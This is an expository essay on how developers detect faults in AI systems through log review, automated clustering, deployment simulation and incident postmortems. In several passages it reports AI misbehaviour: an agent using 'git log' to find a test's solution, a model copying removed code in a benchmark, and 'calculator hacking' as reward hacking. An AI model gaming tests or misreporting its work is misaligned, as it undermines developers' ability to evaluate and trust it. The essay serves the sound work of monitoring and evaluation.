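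In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. The more often the researchers planted one of the letters, the more the students improved at finding it, and they did not improve at all on a letter that was never planted. In an eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter. Planting known faults in logs could likewise draw reviewers' attention towards old problems when the aim is to discover new ones.

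Planted cases also take up time. In the eye-tracking experiment, they made up a quarter of the images and raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Suppose a reviewer can read 200 cases, and a fifth of the real ones are faulty, as in that experiment:

200 × 0.20 × 0.680 ≈ 27

150 × 0.20 × 0.756 ≈ 23

The reviewer would find more real faults without the planted cases. A developer should therefore plant only enough to measure sensitivity, and not rely on them to improve detection.

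### Independent double review

Asking two people to review each case sounds like an obvious safeguard, but the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Even when it works, it uses up review capacity. Two independent reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.5 would together recognise 75% of faults, but they could cover only half as many cases:

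250 × 0.008 × 0.75 = 1.5

Reading 500 different cases once would find two. Single review finds more than double review at any sensitivity. If each reviewer recognises a share s, a pair recognises 2s − s², but the pair covers only half as many cases, so the yield is s − s²/2, which is always less than s. When there are more cases than anyone can read, a second reviewer should usually read new ones. Double review makes more sense for a small set of high-risk cases that reviewers must read in full, because R can't increase there.

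Comparing two reviewers' findings on the same sample gives an estimate of how many faulty cases both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faulty cases, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten, which suggests that the first reviewer catches 60% of faulty cases. If that rate applies to the whole sample, the sample contains about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 faulty cases. Together the reviewers found 16, so both missed about four.

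The estimate is too low if the reviewers share a blind spot, because faults that both overlook appear on neither list. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals. A dialect speaker or a customer-service worker would be a better second reviewer than another engineer from the same team. The reviewers should also work separately, since a reviewer who has seen the first list may simply agree with it.

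### Short sessions

The argument for short sessions is that attention fades. Dewis and colleagues' findings on mind wandering support this, but only indirectly, because they compared rare and common targets, not short and long sessions. Making people slow down may not be enough. In studies that Becker and colleagues summarise, the low-prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and when eye-tracking software showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

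A team could test session length on its own work by spreading planted faults evenly through the day and comparing the share that reviewers catch in the first and second hours. It could then end sessions when the rate drops. Becker and colleagues make a similar suggestion for deciding when a searcher needs a break. Detecting a modest drop would take many planted faults, so the team should combine results from several weeks before changing the schedule.

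### Open reading and checklists

A checklist can make reviewers considerably more sensitive to the faults on it. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists who did a routine reading recognised 39 of the cases (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (93%). Since every patient had a lesion, the study could not show whether the instructions also caused false alarms.

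People who look for one thing may miss another. In another study from the same review, 33 of 50 radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan. But a narrow focus doesn't always have this effect. Radiologists who were told to expect either a liver donor or a kidney donor searched that organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities in it than in the other organ.

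It therefore makes sense to read in two stages. The reviewer starts with open reading, as Husain and Shankar recommend, before seeing any scanner's verdict. The reviewer then goes through a checklist of known faults, opening more of the log where necessary. This order is based on the third apartment experiment, in which the formula did no detectable harm to people who had already made their own estimates. None of these studies tested the two-stage method on AI logs, and reading everything twice would lower R. A team with little time could reserve open reading for a random sample and use the checklist on cases selected for particular risks.

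## Can automated review find faults nobody has named?

Open reading covers only a small share of the traffic, and a scanner searches only for what its instructions describe. Critics of scanning conclude that it only shifts selective attention from the person who reads the logs to the person who writes the instructions.

There is good evidence for this criticism. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an agent that, during a coding test, used the command "git log", which lists a project's past changes, to find the official solution to its task. A language model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the trick. For the coffee-ordering agent, the automated check caught two of the nine recurring faults that people had confirmed in one batch. Zhang and colleagues sorted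 30 such faults by type, and half were of types missing from the judge's scoring rubric, such as losing track of the cart.

Adding examples to a judge model's instructions can make it miss more faults. Zhong and colleagues gave four judge models six examples of agents cheating on tests. Two weaker judges improved, but the share of cheating runs the strongest one caught fell from 86% to 58%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The examples may have narrowed its search to those particular tricks, much as planted letters drew students' attention to similar shapes.

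A better argument for automated review is that software can help without looking for faults itself. It can group similar cases, find groups that fail unusually often, or describe how two sets of logs differ. People can then decide whether anything is wrong.

### Grouping conversations

Anthropic built an early system of this kind to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

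1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm groups the conversations whose embeddings are close together.
4. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
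5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy.

Clio also found problems that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers had missed. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the classifiers sometimes overlooked prohibited content when a user asked for a translation. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a scanner that checked each conversation separately would have missed the network.

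These examples concern misuse by users. Clio is less suited to finding a system's own mistakes, because it groups conversations by a summary of what the user wanted, which puts right and wrong answers about tax together. The question used in the first step therefore steers what Clio finds, just as instructions steer a scanner. To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few users or conversations, so a fault that affects only a handful of people won't appear in the results.

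Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. In a pilot that year, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR each used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them.

### Searching for slices with many errors

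If the log shows which cases failed, software can search for the slices where failures are most common. The simplest way is to try every combination of recorded features. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are 80 slices defined by one feature, 3,120 defined by two and 79,040 defined by three. A program can check them all, but it will miss a fault that depends on something the log does not record as a feature, such as whether the user was being sarcastic.

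*Domino* and similar methods use embeddings to get around this. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies the idea to language models. For each failure, a model describes how the answer differed from the correct one, and the system embeds that description together with the question. Cases that went wrong in similar ways end up close together. For failures at the edge of a group, the system retrieves the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model then compares the failures with these successes and describes what went wrong. Without the successes, it might describe the fault as "questions about dates" even when the tested model gets most dates right.

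An automated reviewer's descriptions of faults can be much more specific than the categories in a fixed list. *ProbeAgent* (2026) produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 agent failures. One described an agent that kept researching until its time ran out and never created the required file. A reviewer with a list of eight broad categories would probably have written "incomplete work". But 536 descriptions is nearly one for every two failures, so someone still has to work out which ones describe the same fault. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) aims for a more compact list, which a language model draws up from a system's own logs. On one benchmark, this list matched experts' fault labels better than the list the benchmark's creators had written by hand.

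All these methods start from cases that someone has marked as failures. They can reveal an unnamed pattern among those cases, but they can't find a fault if everyone recorded the affected cases as successes.

### Comparing two sets of logs

A developer who doesn't know which cases failed can still compare two sets of logs, such as those from two models or from before and after an update. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, summarises what an agent did at each step and why, then places similar actions close together on a map. It highlights areas where one group of agents is much more active than the others, and a person reads a few actions from each area.

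The researchers used it to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a project. The project's history still contained the original code, and the model MiniMax-M2.5 was copying it. After the organisers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

In Commit0 and two tests with known flaws, reviewers who followed Hodoscope's suggested order would have reached a clear case of cheating after one to four actions on average, compared with six to 91 in random order. This comparison somewhat favors Hodoscope because it covered only actions from the group that contained the cheating. A reviewer who did not know which group that was would have to check several groups.

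Hodoscope can also miss a fault that occurs in only a few runs, because a few points don't form a visible cluster. If a fault is equally common in every group, there is no difference to highlight. For example, a chatbot that has always misunderstood a dialect would look the same before and after an update.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe how two other models' answers differ. The two models answer the same questions, and the language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another language model then uses the proposed difference to judge which model wrote each of a set of new answers. The proposal passes if these judgements are sufficiently better than chance.

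The researchers tested the method by giving a model 36 different personas, one at a time. In every run, at least one of the proposals that passed described the planted persona. They then used it on a model after editing ten of its facts. The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change. The method's results also depended on which questions the researchers asked. When they compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposals based on personality questions passed, but about ten of 50 based on a different set of prompts did. On those prompts, the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate answers.

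### False discoveries

A search through thousands of slices will find some that look faulty by chance. If a developer tests 10,000 slices at the 5% level and nothing is wrong with any of them, about 500 will still appear to have a fault:

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

If 20 of the slices are faulty and the test detects 80% of them, the search will report 16 real faults and 499 false ones, so only about 3% of its findings will be real.

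The false findings can look serious. If each slice contains 100 cases and the true failure rate is 5% everywhere, the worst of the 10,000 slices will probably have about 15 failures by chance, three times the average. The developer can probably think of a plausible reason for the difference.

One remedy is to set aside part of the logs before the search begins and test the suspicious slices on that part. There, a slice that looked faulty only by chance will probably return to about five failures in 100. Testing all 515 suspects at the 5% level would remove most of the false ones, but about 25 would remain alongside 13 real faults.

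A correction for multiple tests removes most of the rest. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 515 suspects would need a p-value below about 0.0001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing is wrong.) This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many weaker faults. Pope and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k that satisfies:

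p-value at rank k ≤ (k / number of tests) × 0.05

The developer accepts every finding up to that rank. With 515 tests, 13 findings would pass if the thirteenth-smallest p-value were no more than about 0.0013.

The held-back logs must be independent of the ones used for the search. Pope and colleagues kept all answers to the same question on the same side of the split, and a developer should likewise keep each user's conversations together. A developer who changes a slice's definition after seeing the result needs fresh logs to test it on, as with changes to a scanner's instructions.

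Neither remedy helps if the labels are biased. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how a language model's labelling errors can create a false difference between two groups or reverse a real one. A scanner that wrongly flags dialect speakers more often than other users will do the same in the held-back logs, so people need to label some of those logs by hand.

### Replaying conversations through a new model

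When a developer compares logs from before and after an update, some of the differences may arise because users asked for different things. OpenAI avoids this by giving a new model old requests, which also allows it to look for faults before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure, which OpenAI published in June 2026:

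1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model with fixed instructions to count each known kind, including any that the audit has just found. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
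5. After release, count the same things in real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of the model, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims of having finished a task. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It would therefore have missed a fault in how the model read attachments.

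GPT-5.2 also rarely classified replayed conversations as tests, which matters because models may behave differently when they detect a test. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of traditional tests.

OpenAI's usual alternative was "challenging prompts", requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine categories of prohibited content across three launches. Where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

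This gap is partly due to one category, extremism. The challenging prompts never produced extremist content, so they could not predict a direction for it, which accounts for three of their six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. If small changes are also included, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24. The simulation's clearer advantage is that it also covers categories for which nobody has collected challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, it predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

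The researchers also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They registered this test before GPT-5.4's release and revised their forecasts after it, but before looking at the results. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

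A forecast of no change is bound to do well where little changes, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be. For example, false claims about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted 198, so OpenAI would have had warning of a threefold increase that a forecast of no change missed. But the simulation also predicted 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 when the actual rate was 322, and the previous model's rate of 268 was much closer.

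### Calculator hacking

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an audit that found a previously unnamed fault, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted.

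Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 write new replies in old GPT-5 conversations, and found that the automated audit would have detected the behaviour before release. The old conversations did not need to contain the fault, because GPT-5.1 introduced it in its replies. The goblin investigation, by contrast, began with a researcher's hunch.

This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common fault, and the researchers knew about it before they ran the test. Williams and colleagues themselves describe the result as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

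OpenAI could track the fault once it had a name, but the simulation greatly underestimated its frequency. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected a large fall, but the rate tripled.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that served real users. They say they have since fixed it.

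Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing. The researchers took 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. When GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

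### How much a clean audit proves

Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies in ChatGPT. They ran their automated audit on about 700,000 real conversations after release and found none.

The exact threshold was 0.00286%. A fault that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault, so the chance that at least one of them would appear fewer than ten times was at most 5%.

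But the calculation assumes that the audit finds every new kind of fault that appears at least ten times. If the auditing model classes a behaviour as normal, which Claude Opus 4.6 did with "git log", it will miss the behaviour whether it appears once or 20 times. A developer could test the assumption by giving a model unusual habits, as Pope and colleagues did, and checking whether the audit finds them without a description of what to look for.

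Even a sample of a million conversations would probably not include a fault that occurs once in ten million.

### What outside reviewers can do with public chats

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these through each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

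Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat messages triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although users had written them more than a year before the model existed. But WildChat contains mostly short, simple chats, and errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others.

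Outside reviewers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can show that a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then tried an open search that any outside group could copy. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to report anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of faults. They warn that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the result does not rule out favouritism.

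Outsiders also cannot check their forecasts without the company's real figures. In Anthropic's pilot, researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

### Blind spots that models share

Open search still relies on language models to summarise cases, propose differences and judge replies, so if the reviewing model shares a misconception with the model under review, that misconception will not stand out in any cluster or comparison.

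Two studies from 2025 found that this risk is real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, were especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased.

Using a reviewer from another company seems an obvious remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on claims with known answers. They calculated how often two models both accept a false claim from each model's error rate (p₁ and p₂) and the correlation between their errors (ρ):

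share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Replacing one model with a reviewer that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. In this example, a more accurate reviewer helps more than a less similar one.

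The experiments gave similar results. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding more reviewers may not help much either. They cite a finding that nine leading models together provided only about as much independent information as two.

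Some shared mistakes may come from the task itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automated judge made mistakes in the same places, even with more advanced versions. The models may have learned the same habits in training, or they may not have known unwritten conventions that the human graders knew. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

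A reviewer may also lack the information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that could not see the source document had a balanced accuracy of at most 58.7%, where 50% is chance. More advanced models were hardly any better. With the document, every judge scored at least 77.5%. When missing information is the problem, a developer should give the reviewing model the relevant evidence, such as the order record or the company's current rules, before paying for a stronger model or a second opinion.

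## From a suspected pattern to a confirmed cause and a correction

After a reviewer spots a pattern, someone still has to find the cause, confirm it and fix it. People disagree about whether errors usually persist because nobody notices them or because the organisation fails to connect complaints to a cause or act on them. In the first case, developers should spend more on logs and scanners, while in the second, the money would do more good paying engineers to investigate complaints. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of such investigations.

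### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, staff could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run the models.

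The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much larger input limit. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Users whose first request went to the wrong server were likely to return there for follow-up questions, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

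The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious syntax errors in code. Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic said that an update to its serving software had caused 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1, and that it had undone the update for that model. The dates match the second bug, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 for another five days. Anthropic had probably fixed the bug in Opus 4.1 before it knew that Sonnet 4 was also affected.

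The third bug was the hardest to trace. A language model picks each token from a list of probable ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, so they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a different bug, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Whether the shortcut failed depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

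Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the harm, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that makes a syntax error may see the error message, correct the mistake and pass the test, even though the error would waste a user's time. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so storing more conversations would have made little difference without wider access to them.

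Linking records can be harder than collecting them. The best evidence is from 29 August, when complaints rose sharply on the same day as the traffic change. Anthropic knew about both, but staff did not immediately link them because the change seemed routine.

### How two faults can look like noise

Each bug produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints seemed to describe random variation. Suppose, for example, that phone users and people who return to old conversations each make up 10% of traffic, with no overlap. One fault affects phone users in weeks 2 and 3, and another affects returning users in weeks 3 and 4. The failure rate for everyone else varies because requests are harder in some weeks.

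| Week | Phone users | Returning users | Everyone else | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 4% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 15% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5.8% |

The total for week 3, for instance, is 0.10 × 15% + 0.10 × 15% + 0.80 × 4% = 6.2%. Each fault triples the failure rate in its own slice, but the total never changes by more than 0.4 points.

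The total also makes the first correction look useless. Engineers fix the phone fault at the end of week 3, but overall failures fall by only 0.2 points because everyone else has a harder week. If the engineers watched only the total, they might conclude that they had fixed the wrong thing and undo the fix.

### Three product changes in 2026

Complaints rose again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product.

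On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster, and the company misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. It made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April it reversed the decision.

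On 26 March Anthropic tried to make old sessions resume faster by clearing the model's earlier reasoning after an hour without activity. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn instead of just once, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and staff use. It affected only sessions that had been left idle, so a test that runs without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

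On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. As part of the investigation, engineers later removed lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits on 20 April. A drop in one test could be due to chance, but that is less likely when it appears in two models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays a user's report that instructions to be brief remained after the reversal.

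Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. When Laurenzo's complaint drew attention to an analysis of one developer's logs, Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that one suspected change had only hidden the reasoning from view. His reply addressed only that change, and the caching bug was still active or had only just been fixed.

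The time between introducing and correcting each of the six faults varied widely.

| Fault | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Wrong tokens from a shortcut | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–17 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
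| Reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The two longest-lasting faults were the misrouting, which engineers did not know about, and the lower effort setting, which Anthropic had chosen deliberately and announced to users. Better detection would have led to an earlier fix for the misrouting, but probably not for the effort setting.

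### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small random group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. A week of harder requests affects both groups, so a difference between them points to the new version. The developer should compare the groups within slices of the data as well as in total.

Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but this did not catch the 2025 bugs. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a group that makes 1,000 requests will have about eight misrouted. Even if all eight fail, they are hard to distinguish from random variation when the group normally has about 50 failures. The misrouting also became serious only because of another change 24 days later. A staged release can miss a fault that needs time to appear, which is why Anthropic now plans "soak periods" in which some changes run for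 a while before a wider release.

A rollback, which restores an earlier version, can stop the harm before anyone knows the cause. It also tests whether a suspected change caused the failures. If failures in the affected slice return to their old level, the change was probably responsible. If they rise again when the developer restores the change for a small group, the evidence is much stronger, but those users are exposed to the fault again. Rolling back a release that contains 20 changes doesn't show which of them was at fault.

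### Removing one change at a time

If exactly one of 64 changes caused a fault, an engineer can identify that change in six tests by undoing half of the remaining candidates each time. This works only if the test reliably reveals the fault. It can also mislead when two faults are present, because failures continue after the engineer has undone the change that caused one of them.

Harmful combinations of changes are harder to find than single harmful changes. Anthropic found that the limits on length hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Ten changes can be removed one at a time in ten tests, but they form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations. Removing one line at a time can therefore miss two lines that do harm only together, or that each do the same harm on their own.

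OpenAI dealt with this problem by simplifying its system. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of complaints that the company's coding agent had got worse after a new model launched on 15 September 2025. Neither staff use nor the main product figures showed a problem. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn optional code on or off. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations (2⁶⁰), too many to test.

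The team also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the conversation and the exact hardware that had handled it. The team then looked for features of requests, such as the software version or the server, that predicted whether users would keep using the product. This analysis gave some support to tests that had found slightly worse performance on older hardware, and OpenAI took that hardware out of service. A separate bug made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found several small causes and changes in how people used the product, but no single large cause.

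OpenAI had missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, describes a security measure, released on 1 October, that deleted settings some programs need to find their libraries. The programs still ran, but some became much slower, by a factor of 11 in one test. The deletion happened before most logging had started and produced no warning, so better feedback tools had not been enough to find it. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a correction the next day, 100 days after the fault's release. This is the developer's own account, although OpenAI's release notes thanked johnzfitch for the investigation.

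### Continuous tests on live systems

A laboratory test on a correctly configured server cannot detect misrouting. Anthropic's live system would have misrouted about eight of a thousand test requests in early August 2025, and 160 in the worst hour, if each request had started a new conversation. Anthropic later promised to run tests on its live system continuously.

Frequent testing can be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly asked models for a single token and recorded the probabilities they gave to possible answers. Hourly checks of 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. A shift in these probabilities shows that something has changed, but not that answers have become worse. Two of the companies contacted declined to give details, so the researchers could not confirm those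 changes.

Testing whether answers have got worse takes more questions, but far fewer if the old and new versions answer the same ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing the results question by question. Suppose that the old version answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 470. If someone treats the two scores as independent, a drop this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Now suppose that the versions' results differ on only 100 questions, and that the old version was right on 65 of these and the new one on 35:

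share of changed results that got worse = 65 / (65 + 35) = 65%

If the update did no harm, each changed result would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The chance of at least 65 out of 100 getting worse would be about 0.2%, the same as the chance of at least 65 heads in 100 coin tosses.

The method allows for answers that change even when the model hasn't got worse. The same model can answer differently on different hardware, or when a server processes its request alongside others, so simply counting changed answers would produce false alarms. Kübler and colleagues found that they could attribute drops as small as 0.3% to a real decline. They also recommend leaving out questions whose results rarely change, since these use compute without helping to detect a decline. But even a sensitive comparison can't detect problems that occur only in situations the questions don't include, such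 as a session left idle for an hour.

### Did the promised changes work?

In 2025 Anthropic also promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening privacy. Six months later, three more faults reached customers. These faults were in Claude Code and did not affect the systems behind the 2025 bugs, so they show that the improvements had not covered the whole product, but not that the earlier changes had failed.

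After the second episode, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as its customers, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the product's standing instructions. It also said it would use soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less intelligent. OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup its customers used during the Codex investigation, and created a permanent team to study real-world performance.

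The companies have published little evidence of results. Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about this one bug and did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. The four-day correction in April was the fastest of the six, but engineers were already searching for faults when they found that one. A better test would be to introduce known faults into a protected copy of the product and measure how long staff take to trace them.

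### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how long an organisation can leave evidence of a systematic error unexamined. From October 2013 to August 2015, its automated system, MiDAS, decided whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, the system worked without human backup and judged cases dating back to 2007.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the fraud findings checked in a partial review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number of wrong findings at 20,965 of 22,427. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that by the end of the full review in August 2017, the state had reversed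 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator, and was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The agency said that in most of these reversals, people had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. The error was treating an overpayment as evidence of dishonesty.

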